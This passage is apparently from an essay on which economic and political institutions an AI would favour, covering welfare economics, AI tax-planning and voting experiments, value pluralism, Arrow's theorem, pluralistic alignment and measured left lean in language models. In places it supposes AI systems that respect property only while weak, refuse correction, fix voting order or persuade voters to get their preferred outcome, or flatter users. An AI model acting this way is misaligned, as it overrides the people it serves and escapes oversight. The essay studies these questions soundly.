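| First | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 8 |

If a tonne of paperclips counts the same as a tonne of staples, the successor uses the first two works for paperclips and the third for staples, which gives 16 tonnes of paperclips and 8 of staples. If paperclips count three times as much, it switches the third works to paperclips too, because the 4 tonnes made there would count as 12, more than the 8 tonnes of staples. It then makes 20 tonnes of paperclips and no staples.

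The two AIs will accept only weights that give each at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Suppose the winner of a fight gets all three works, and each side loses the equivalent of 1 tonne a day of its own product. If the paperclip maker would win with probability 0.6, it can expect 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 tonnes of paperclips a day, and the staple maker can expect 0.4 × 15 − 1 = 5 tonnes of staples. Equal weights give both more than that, so both could agree to them.

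If the paperclip maker has a 0.95 probability of winning a fight, it can expect 18 tonnes of paperclips from fighting, so it will reject equal weights, which give it only 16. The staple maker expects a net loss from fighting, so it has to accept almost any offer. They might settle on weights of 2:1, which make the successor indifferent between making paperclips and staples at the third works, and agree that it will make staples there one day in four. That would give an average of 19 tonnes of paperclips and 2 of staples.

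The weights follow bargaining power because neither AI has any reason to give the other more than it must. People could also be parties to such a merger, but only if they had something to offer or could do damage by refusing. Otherwise they would get a weight of zero, unless one of the parties cared about them.

A successor that controlled everything would be a singleton, with nobody left to trade with. It might still use prices internally. In 1988 the computer scientists Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running large software systems as markets, in which programs would buy and sell resources such as memory and processor time. A merged AI could organise its own programs this way because, as Hayek argued, knowledge is scattered. But all of the programs would work for one owner. The successor would have replaced private property among independent agents with a common plan, and that plan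 would serve its founders in proportion to their power rather than distribute resources according to need.

Which institutions best serve an AI's goal therefore depends on how many agents there are, how powerful each is and whether they can make binding agreements. A paperclip maker might favour different institutions at different times without changing its goal. If it were one of many agents under effective courts, it would do well to defend everyone's property, including its own. If it later had a single strong rival and each could inspect the other's design, it might do better to merge with that rival. If it became stronger than everyone else combined and could fight them while losing almost nothing, it would have little reason to respect their property. Its earlier support for property rights would have been tactical, like its support for central planning when it hoped to become the planner.

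## Would an AI that cares about everyone share things equally?

A paperclip maker that respects other people's property while it is weak has no reason to share anything once it is strong, but an AI whose final goal was human well-being would have a reason to share. According to an old argument from economics, it would give everyone the same amount, even if nobody had taught it any political views.

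### The case for equal shares

The argument depends on a social welfare function, a rule that combines how well each person fares into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose the AI ranks outcomes by total well-being, as utilitarians recommend. Suppose also that each extra unit of resources helps a person less than the last, and that everyone benefits equally from the same amount. Moving a unit from someone rich to someone poor then helps the poor person more than it hurts the rich one, so the AI keeps moving units until everyone has the same amount.

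Economists often model well-being as the logarithm of a person's resources, because the logarithm rises more and more slowly. In this model, going from 10 units to 20 helps as much as going from 50 to 100. If two people share 100 units, a 50/50 split gives the highest total well-being, ln 50 + ln 50 = 7.82. A 90/10 split gives ln 90 + ln 10 = 6.80.

The economist Arthur Pigou used this reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare*, but only for transfers between people "of similar temperament". Abba Lerner tried to do without that condition in *The Economics of Control* (1944). He accepted that some people may get more out of their income than others, but thought nobody could tell who they were, and that equal shares were the best policy for a planner who didn't know. The economist Meade (1945) called Lerner's proof "interesting and elegant" in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*.

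For example, suppose one of the two people gets twice as much well-being as the other from any amount. The best division is 67 units for that person and 33 for the other. Compared with equal shares, a 67/33 split raises total well-being by 0.17 if the planner gives the larger share to the right person, but lowers it by 0.52 if the planner gives it to the wrong one. A planner who can only guess should therefore divide the units equally.

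Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, made the proof rigorous and then used it to argue against Lerner. If somebody could measure people's capacity for satisfaction, the same reasoning would justify inequality. A hundred Americans might turn out to be such efficient "pleasure machines" that each should have ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality was a more fundamental ideal than total satisfaction.

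The objection is stronger against an AI than it was against the governments of the 1940s. An AI that knew people very well might tell who benefits more. In the example, it should move from 50/50 to 67/33 once it is a little over 75% sure which person that is. Lerner's argument relies on ignorance of who benefits more, so greater intelligence could make a benevolent AI less egalitarian.

### Why add up well-being?

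An AI could also combine people's well-being in other ways, for instance by looking only at whoever is worst off. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. In a common modern version, his theorem has three premises:

1. What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
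2. What is good overall obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with two people and some fruit. Ann would like an apple and Bob would like a strawberry. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, the coin decides which of the two gets theirs. Ann has a 50% chance of her apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them. By the third premise, they are also equally good overall. If V stands for overall value, and V is 0 when nobody gets any fruit, then

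½ V(both) = ½ V(only Ann) + ½ V(only Bob),

and so V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob).

People who value equality for its own sake will object to calling the lotteries equally good, because Ann and Bob always end up equal in one and never in the other. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that such people have a principled reason to reject the third premise.

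The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the premise for a "Friendly AI", one built to act on humanity's combined preferences. It warns that an AI with a separate term for equality might do something that everyone opposes. Suppose the AI can either give two people 29 units each or toss a coin to decide who gets 90 and who gets 10. With logarithmic utility, each of them values the coin toss as much as 30 certain units, so both prefer it to 29. An AI that cared enough about equality would still give them 29 each. An egalitarian can reply that after the toss, one of them will have 10 units and wish the AI had overruled them. The theorem can't settle this dispute, because it assumes the premise.

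The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. If one person's utility counts nine times as much as the other's, the AI maximises 9 ln x + ln(100 − x), and the best division is 90/10. The paperclip maker and the staple maker agreed on such a weighted sum, with weights that reflected their power. Equal weights require a further premise, such as that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* (Ben West, 2020), Harsanyi's own reason for equal weights was that a rational and impartial judge would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

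The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the theorem adds up utilities, which are numbers that represent how good various gambles are for someone but may not measure well-being. For example, if utility were the square root of well-being, two people with a well-being of 5 each would have a total utility of 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 would have only 3.16, even though both pairs have the same total well-being. An AI that added up such utilities would be a prioritarian, giving extra weight to the worse off. Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Utilitarians and prioritarians both choose 50/50 for two people who benefit alike, so the dispute hardly matters in that case.

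### Changing one assumption at a time

Whether an AI would choose equal shares depends on the assumptions more than the simple example suggests. The table shows how it would divide the 100 units under different assumptions.

| Assumption | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both benefit alike, and each unit helps less than the last | 50 | 50 |
| The first person benefits twice as much from any amount | 67 | 33 |
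| The first person has to spend 20 units on medicine before anything else helps | 60 | 40 |
| Every unit helps as much as the last | Any division is equally good | |
| People deserve what they produce, and the first person produced 90 units | 90 | 10 |
| The first person benefits twice as much, but only the worst-off person's well-being counts | 9.5 | 90.5 |

The assumption about desert gives the AI a different goal. Thurow (1973), in *Toward a Definition of Economic Justice*, lists desert among several standards of fairness and notes that nineteenth-century liberals measured contribution by what a free market would pay. An AI that respected property rights would also care about how people acquired their units, and might leave a 90/10 division in place however much the poorer person would gain from a transfer.

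Looking only at the worst off is the "maximin" rule, which the philosopher John Rawls thought people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Maximin and utilitarianism can lead to very different treatment of disabled people. If the second person benefits half as much from everything because of an illness, a utilitarian AI gives them less than an equal share, but a maximin AI gives them nearly everything.

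The communist principle is to distribute resources according to need, so equal shares satisfy it only when people's needs are equal. Someone who has to buy medicine, for example, might need 60 units of resources to be as well off as a healthy person with 40. A utilitarian AI would give the person who needs medicine the larger share, as the communist principle requires, but it would also give extra resources to a healthy person who simply enjoyed them more.

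### What if sharing shrinks the total?

The table assumes that there are 100 units to share however the AI divides them. Lerner knew this was unrealistic, because people who get the same income whatever they do may work less. But equal sharing would still produce more total well-being than a 90/10 split as long as there were more than 60 units to share, since 30 units each give the same total well-being as 90 and 10. A maximin AI would accept a fall to 20 units, because each person would then have 10, as much as the worse-off person gets in the 90/10 split.

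The AI could also compromise between these two extremes by allowing just enough inequality to keep people working. Two research teams have trained AI systems to look for such compromises.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the software company Salesforce, simulates an economy in which AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them and earn money by building houses. Some agents are better builders than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, an AI planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents learn by trial and error to maximise their after-tax income without working too much, while the planner learns which taxes produce the most social welfare.

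Zheng and colleagues defined social welfare either as the sum of the agents' utilities, with more weight given to those with low incomes, or as equality multiplied by productivity. In an economy with four agents, the planner scored more than 8% higher than the Saez tax, a standard formula from economic theory, on weighted utility and more than 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The planner did better even though high earners learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years.

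With four agents, the planner settled on similar taxes for both definitions. When there were ten, the tax schedules diverged, and rates were lower overall when the goal was equality times productivity. The policy therefore depended on the goal the designers had set. It also depended on the options they gave the planner. It could change tax rates but couldn't put the forests into common ownership, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an AI would want to do that.

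An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on human players. The tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax and did better on welfare weighted towards low incomes. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), described the work as a proof of concept and did not endorse using the learned policies in real policymaking. A later system, *TaxAgent* (2025), uses a language model to set taxes and also produced better results than the Saez tax in simulation.

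### An AI that wanted votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained a system to win votes so that they didn't have to choose a definition of welfare. They used an online game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines each player's share.

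Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and each of the others puts in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared three standard rules, which would pay out as follows:

| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal payments | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

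Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4, because the coin grows to 1.6 and is split four ways. Each player does best by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others put in, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player had little reason to.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, including how they voted. A learning system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the learned rule and one rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule got 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against libertarianism and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players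 had 2 or 4 coins each, it got 47.4% against liberal egalitarianism, which is not reliably different from an even split.

The learned rule resembled liberal egalitarianism, since it rewarded players according to the share of their coins they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. So the voters liked a rule that helped the poor but penalised people who didn't contribute. The learned rule also won 63.3% of votes against the decisions of human referees, although the referees had practised and earned £2 for every vote.

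Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who formed a majority. The rich player stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule based on human behaviour.

These results come from volunteers in Britain and America who played for a few pounds, and the researchers said that they did not support "AI government". Still, the results count against the idea that an AI would arrive at equal shares by giving people what they want, because most voters wanted effort to matter, at least when income depended on it.

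### Does automation remove the cost of sharing?

If machines did all the work, paying some people more than others would not increase output, because there would be no contributions to reward or free riders to punish. The usual economic argument against equal shares, that they reduce the incentive to work, would therefore be much weaker.

The argument that unequal shares create useful incentives would keep some of its force. People may choose which new ideas to try more carefully when they risk their own resources than when they will get the same income anyway. AIs with goals of their own might work better if someone paid them, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. Owners who expect to lose everything once automation is complete also have a reason to stop investing before then.

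Charlie Guthmann thinks such losses would no longer matter once there is artificial superintelligence, or ASI (*In Defense of ASI Socialism*, Effective Altruism Forum, August 2026). Guthmann would prefer to stop improving AI before then, but otherwise wants the state to take over everyone's capital just before superintelligence arrives. The state would then hand control to the AI, under a constitution that requires equal distribution. The AI could use markets if they helped. Guthmann argues that even if this system were only 1% as efficient as capitalism with superintelligence, it would produce more than enough for everybody to live very well.

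That may be true, but an AI that adds up well-being wouldn't necessarily choose the system. Guthmann fears a future in which 10,000 people control 90% of everything. Suppose everyone else shared the remaining 10% equally. Nearly all of humanity would then have ten times as much as under an equal system with 1% of the oligarchy's output, so with logarithmic utility the AI would choose the oligarchy.

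Greater wealth wouldn't change this, because logarithmic utility depends only on proportions. Equal sharing beats a 90/10 split until it shrinks the total by 40%, whether there are 100 units or 100 million. Guthmann therefore needs a further assumption, for example that more wealth stops benefiting people beyond some level. This is plausible for food and clothes but less so for things that remain scarce, like flats in New York, and Guthmann leaves the AI to work out how to handle those.

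The post's better argument is that, without a plan like this, people who happened to be rich when superintelligence arrived might "own galaxies and control politics". That is a good reason to spread ownership widely, but the plan would concentrate control in a single AI.

### Equal shares without common ownership

A commenter, Ryan-Baylon, made this objection, calling the plan "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler" and unlike any socialism anyone has defended. Guthmann admitted using the word loosely, but doubted that the plan was more authoritarian than letting existing fortunes grow without limit.

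Ryan-Baylon also objected to treating distribution as a problem that enough information would solve. The table of divisions supports the objection. An AI could know everything about how two people benefit from resources and still have to decide whether to maximise the total or help whoever is worst off. Someone has to make that choice before the AI can follow an "equal distribution" constitution.

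It is also unclear what would make the AI follow the constitution. If the AI lets people correct it, whoever runs the state can have the constitution rewritten. Guthmann wants to act early because the owners of an obedient superintelligence could use it for their own goals, but officials could do the same. If the AI doesn't accept correction, it will share equally only if that is already one of its goals.

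Other commenters suggested ways of spreading wealth without giving everything to one ruler. David Mathers asked why society shouldn't keep capitalism and make everyone a capitalist once AIs can be the workers, though he saw risks for the AIs' welfare. Another commenter mentioned a proposal to give each person an equal slice of the reachable universe, roughly a galaxy each, which they could sell. Guthmann considered that much better than letting 10,000 people control nearly everything.

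Both suggestions begin with equal shares and keep private ownership of the means of production. In *Why Not Socialism*, Joshi argues against the philosopher G. A. Cohen that a socialism which allows such ownership is hard to distinguish from capitalism. Equality might not last, because some people would sell their galaxies and others would accumulate them. An AI that wanted to keep shares equal would have to forbid such sales or keep redistributing the proceeds.

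Someone can argue for equal incomes without supporting central planning, as Lerner did. According to Meade, Lerner wanted a progressive income tax and public ownership of natural monopolies, but he preferred competition wherever it worked and thought that running an economy from a central office would end in "utter confusion".

Common ownership also requires that people control what they own. *In Defense of ASI Socialism* compares life under the plan to that of gorillas in a zoo, who get a fixed amount of food and are otherwise left alone. The keepers could give every gorilla the same number of bananas, but the gorillas would still have no say in running the zoo. An AI that cared only about well-being would let people govern themselves only to the extent that this made them better off. If they voted for a 90/10 split and the AI was sure that 50/50 would be better for them, it would overrule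 the vote.

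## Is there one best political system for an optimiser to find?

An AI that overrules a vote because it is sure that 50/50 would make people better off has decided that well-being matters more than self-government. Many people would decide the other way, and the AI's figures on well-being can't show that they are mistaken. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as well-being and liberty, which can conflict and can't all be reduced to one. If it is true, there may be no best political system for an AI to find, however intelligent it is.

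### Berlin's objection to the perfect society

The best-known pluralist is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose ideas Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, applies to the Soviet Revolution. Berlin wrote that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". For example, a government that closes private schools to give every child an equal start takes away some parents' freedom to choose. A monist, who believes in one ultimate value, can resolve this conflict by asking which option contributes more to that value. But Berlin also thought that liberty, equality and justice are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure and no formula ranks them in every case. The planner of bread and machines needed weights before it could calculate anything, and if Berlin was right, no set of weights for liberty and equality is correct.

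Marx expected conflicts of this kind to disappear. In his communist society, people would move freely between hunting, fishing and debating, and would need no individual rights to protect them from one another. Crowder says Berlin shared the aim of ending exploitation but thought this picture of the society that would follow was incoherent. Berlin also thought it was dangerous, because almost any sacrifice can seem worthwhile if it leads to a perfect society.

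The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism. A pluralist can think that slavery is wrong everywhere and that liberty and equality are objectively good, so pluralism is compatible with moral realism. If an AI knew every moral truth, one of those truths might be that liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale.

Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone who turns down a job abroad to look after a parent may be certain this was right and still feel they lost something. If there were only one value, they would have chosen more of it over less, and it is hard to see what they would regret. The philosopher Thomas Hurka replies that monists can explain some regret too. If ten units of pleasure go to Bob instead of five to Ann, the total is higher, but Ann has none, and anyone who cares about her can regret that.

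Crowder admits that no argument proves pluralism, and that further reflection might one day show how all our values fit together. He thinks this is unlikely because more than two thousand years of philosophy have not produced a convincing formula for doing so. That record is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might succeed where people have failed, though any expectation that it will is a guess.

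### Disagreement among well-informed people

John Rawls gave a reason to expect lasting disagreement even if Berlin was wrong, which is that people can disagree reasonably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, reasonable disagreement comes from the normal use of human reason in fairly good conditions, not just from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest. Rawls called its causes the "burdens of judgement". *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence* (Althorpe, 2019) lists six, which the table applies to a dispute about nationalising the railways.

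| Burden of judgement | Example | Could a more intelligent adviser settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is complex and conflicting | Would trains run on time under public ownership? | Often |
| People give considerations different weights | Do cheap fares matter more than low taxes? | Not with facts alone |
| Concepts are vague | Should a "fair" fare reflect the cost of the journey or the passenger's income? | It could list the meanings, but someone has to choose one |
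| Experience of life shapes how people judge | A former striker and a former shareholder trust the state to different degrees | It could explain the difference |
| Moral considerations pull in different directions | The state promised investors a return, but passengers need the money more | Not with facts alone |
| No society has room for every value | The same line can't be both a commune's project and a private firm | Better technology might make more room |

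Althorpe thinks the first burden works differently from those that depend on people's experience. Two meteorologists may disagree about Sunday's weather because the data are messy, and better data would help. But suppose one person wants to put poverty first and another the environment, though they agree on all the statistics and even on what is bad about poverty and climate change. They rank the two problems differently because one grew up in public housing and the other spent weekends camping.

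Althorpe adds that people can't fully communicate such experience to each other. An AI that had read millions of life stories might understand both people better than they understand each other. It would then know why they use different weights, but not which weights to use. It could still settle the factual part of many political disputes.

### Three voters and three economies

An AI that didn't want to choose the weights could ask people which system they prefer. Suppose three voters rank a planned economy, a mixed economy and a market economy as follows:

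| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Planned | Mixed | Market |
| Second voter | Mixed | Market | Planned |
| Third voter | Market | Planned | Mixed |

A majority prefers planned to mixed (the first and third voters), mixed to market (the first and second), and market to planned (the second and third). Whichever system the AI introduces, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

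Holding the votes one after another produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If planned faces mixed first, planned wins and then loses to market. If mixed faces market first, mixed wins and then loses to planned. If market faces planned first, market wins and then loses to mixed. An AI that promised to obey the majority could get whichever system it wanted by choosing the order of the votes.

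Majority preferences don't always form a cycle like this. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) mentions a result by Duncan Black that rules out cycles when preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. On the line from planned through mixed to market, only the third voter doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because they think a mixed economy combines the bureaucracy of one extreme with the inequality of the other. If they preferred mixed to planned, mixed would beat both alternatives. But political systems differ in more than one respect, so a voter like this is not especially strange.

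Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without circles while also meeting three conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place the preferred option higher. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

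For example, a rule could give two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. That avoids circles, but here all three systems tie at three points. In other cases, it would break Arrow's second condition, because voters could change the collective ranking of planned and market economies just by moving the mixed economy up or down their lists.

### Measuring how much people care

Arrow's rules use only the order of people's preferences. Eckersley notes that this restriction may not apply to an AI, which might be able to compare how much an outcome matters to different people. Suppose it measures how well each voter would fare under each system:

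| | Planned | Mixed | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Second voter | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Third voter | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Sum | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Product | 216 | 210 | 180 |
| Lowest | 4 | 5 | 3 |

These numbers fit the rankings above and get rid of the circle. An AI that adds them up chooses the market economy. One that multiplies them, which gives some extra weight to people who are badly off, chooses the planned economy. One that considers only the worst-off person chooses the mixed economy. Comparing people's well-being therefore avoids Arrow's theorem, but in this example the AI still has to choose among the three rules.

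### Should an AI have an exact objective?

Eckersley thinks that in some cases no satisfactory trade-off exists for anyone to find. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. An AI that ran an economy for long enough would face such comparisons, because its policies would affect how many people were born. Eckersley presents a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which the following four worlds illustrate:

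1. A thousand people have excellent lives, with a well-being of 100 each.
2. The same thousand people have 101 each, and there are also a million people whose lives are barely worth living, with 1 each.
3. Everyone in the second world has 2.
4. Everyone in the second world has 3.

The second world seems at least as good as the first, because the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone gains, assuming the gains to a million people outweigh the losses to a thousand. The fourth is better than the third for everyone. So the fourth is better than the first. But many people think that a thousand excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so they have to reject one of these judgements.

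An AI that maximised total well-being would choose the fourth world, which has a total of about 3 million against 100,000 in the first. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such an answer into a system that makes high-stakes decisions, since there is no political consensus about which judgement to give up. Letting the AI learn its objective from people wouldn't help, because supervisors who compared the worlds in pairs would give it the same contradictory judgements. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between freedom, knowledge and fairness, and suspects there are more theorems about well-being only because economists have modelled it for so long.

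Eckersley therefore proposes giving AIs uncertain objectives, and proves how much uncertainty they need. Suppose an AI tries to respect all three of the voters' majority verdicts but can leave some comparisons open. It has to leave at least two open. If it left only the comparison between planned and market open, the other two verdicts would settle it, because if planned is better than mixed and mixed is better than market, then planned is better than market.

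Alternatively, the AI could assign a probability to each verdict being wrong. Any ranking without a circle contradicts at least one of the three verdicts, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. With a circle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more, which is 1/4 for the four worlds. An AI with an objective that is uncertain in this way could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask people to decide.

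An optimiser could, however, act on any complete ranking. Arrhenius's theorem shows that no ranking fits all our moral judgements, but many rankings fit only some of them or none. A paperclip maker can rank all four worlds by the number of paperclips in each. An AI whose developers made common ownership its final goal could pursue it just as single-mindedly, despite Berlin's objections. Eckersley's argument is about what developers should build, so it doesn't predict what an AI will want.

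Uncertainty also has drawbacks. If an AI can't decide how to change an economy and does nothing, the existing owners keep what they have. If it asks for supervision instead, its supervisors will decide according to their own politics.

### Which systems can a pluralist rule out?

Pluralists can still hold that some political systems are better than others. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable options, which have no common unit of value, from incomparable ones, which nobody can compare. A state that starves and imprisons its citizens does worse than Denmark on liberty, equality and well-being, so we can rank the two without deciding how much equality a unit of liberty is worth.

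Comparisons are possible even when each option is better in some way. Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, say that reason obviously doesn't require one value to win every conflict, but obviously can help decide particular cases. Crowder gives the example of a judge, who should put justice before loyalty, and a parent at a child's football match, who may put loyalty first. In the same way, an AI might have good reasons to recommend rationing after an earthquake and markets once the roads reopen, without believing in one best system.

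According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls rejected a socialist command economy because it would give the state too much power and threaten freedoms such as the choice of occupation. He also rejected laissez-faire capitalism and even the capitalist welfare state, because both leave a rich minority in control of the economy. That left two systems he thought could be just. In a property-owning democracy, the government spreads private ownership of productive assets widely. In liberal socialism, workers manage their firms.

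Rawls relied on his own principles of justice, which libertarians and Marxists both dispute. An AI that accepted them would reject central planning by a powerful state, but it would still have to choose between widely spread private ownership and a form of socialism. The principles don't settle who should own the means of production, which is the question that matters most to communists.

### Does pluralism favour liberalism?

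If people reasonably disagree about values, it seems natural to let them live by different ones, which sounds like liberalism. If pluralism about values does imply liberalism, it favours liberalism over communism and can't be a neutral standpoint for judging between them.

The philosopher John Gray thinks that incommensurable values undermine any general case for liberalism or any other ideology, as Crowder (1998) explains in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*. Liberals put certain liberties first, while communists and conservatives put other things first, and Gray sees no rational way to rank these sets of priorities except in particular cases. He defends liberal institutions only where the local culture already supports them. Crowder objects that this would justify human rights only in places where the argument for them is least needed.

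Crowder originally agreed that pluralism gives liberals no support, and Berlin and Williams wrote their paper in reply. He later changed his mind, and in the 2017 paper he argues that anyone who takes pluralism seriously should care about the full range of human values, and should therefore want institutions that let people pursue as many of them as possible. He thinks liberal rights do this best. He also argues that people who have to choose between incommensurable goods need to think for themselves, which makes personal autonomy especially important. He adds a historical argument that people value freedom more once modern industry has met their basic needs. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects a similar argument by the political theorist William Galston.

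Crowder's argument gives pluralists a reason to favour liberal rights, but other reasons may outweigh it. A liberal country has room for monks, traders and voluntary communes, but less room for solidarity that depends on everyone taking part, which some communists value most. Crowder accepts that diversity and autonomy don't override everything else, since claiming that they do would be a form of monism.

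Liberal rights also leave many economic questions open. Berlin was willing to give up some liberty for greater equality, and Rawls thought socialism could respect the same basic rights as a property-owning democracy. An AI that accepted Crowder's argument would oppose a one-party state, but it might still support public ownership.

### Building AI for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without needing to discover which moral principles are true. Much recent research pursues a related aim under the name "pluralistic alignment". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as an alternative to combining everyone's values into one ranking, since different groups can set their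 own targets.

Researchers distinguish three versions of pluralism. If someone asks a language model whether the state should own the railways, a model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whichever point of view the user asks for. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a given population do, so if 60% of a country favours public ownership, the model answers yes 60% of the time.

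Each version requires someone to make a political choice. Under Overton pluralism, somebody has to decide whether abolishing private property counts as a reasonable answer. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose values a model represents and when steering it is legitimate. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that matching a population's opinions may amplify its prejudices. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid all three. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that they usually want a product that behaves consistently, which encourages them to smooth over differences between people.

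Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that AI should bring disagreement into the open. They say a model should admit the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change its position for good reasons rather than because a user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to go along with users and scored poorly on revising their answers for good reasons. Newer models have replaced both, but the test shows that a model can seem open to every view simply because it agrees with whoever is talking.

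Pluralistic answers work better for conversations than for economies. A model can tell one user that the state should own the railways and another that it shouldn't, but a country has to adopt one law about who owns them. Some researchers therefore turn to voting rules, hypothetical contracts or written constitutions to combine people's views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that these methods don't explicitly account for changes in people's values, and interacting with AI may be one cause of those changes. In the three-voter example, an AI could end the circle and decide the winner by persuading the third voter to prefer a mixed economy to a planned one.

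Rawls argued that citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons that others could accept as free and equal people. He admitted in *Public Reason Revisited* that those who want to decide such questions by the whole truth as they see it will reject this. An AI that was certain it had found the best economic system might well reject it too. Althorpe argues that people can be confident in a belief and still have good reason not to impose it on others, who lack the experience that supports it. An AI could accept that argument and keep trying to persuade people, but only if it cared whether they had their own reasons to agree.

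## Do language models move to the left as they become more capable?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested give left-leaning answers to political questions, and in some studies larger models lean further left than smaller ones. This could be an early sign that greater intelligence leads machines to one set of political values, but it could also arise because the models learned from much the same text, or because small models answer almost at random.

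### A German election quiz

The clearest size trend comes from Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025). *Large Means Left* tested seven models that anyone can download on the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that a German public agency publishes before major elections. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 political statements, and the website shows how closely they match each party. Each model answered the statements once in German and once in English.

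A model scores one point with a party for each answer they share, half a point when only one of them is neutral, and nothing when one agrees and the other disagrees. Dividing the total by 38 gives their rate of agreement. Exler and colleagues then calculated the average left-right position of a hypothetical parliament in which five parties hold seats in proportion to these rates. They followed the real seating order, with Die Linke (the Left Party) at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1.

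Suppose a model's rates of agreement with these parties are 70%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 40%. The average seat is then at (−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 25 + 40)/290 = −0.13, a leftward score of 13%. Even a model that copied all of Die Linke's answers would score far below 100%, because it would share some answers with the other parties. If its rates of agreement with the other four parties were 75%, 75%, 40% and 30%, it would score only 27%, so a small score can reflect a clear lean.

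Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% on average, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger models 22%. The models ranked in the same order by score as by size.

The pattern is neat, but it comes from only seven models, and the two largest were both versions of Meta's Llama. Model generation and language also mattered. Llama 3 models scored about 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, and translating the statements changed a model's score by 3.5 points on average. Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English.

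### Preferences that grow more alike

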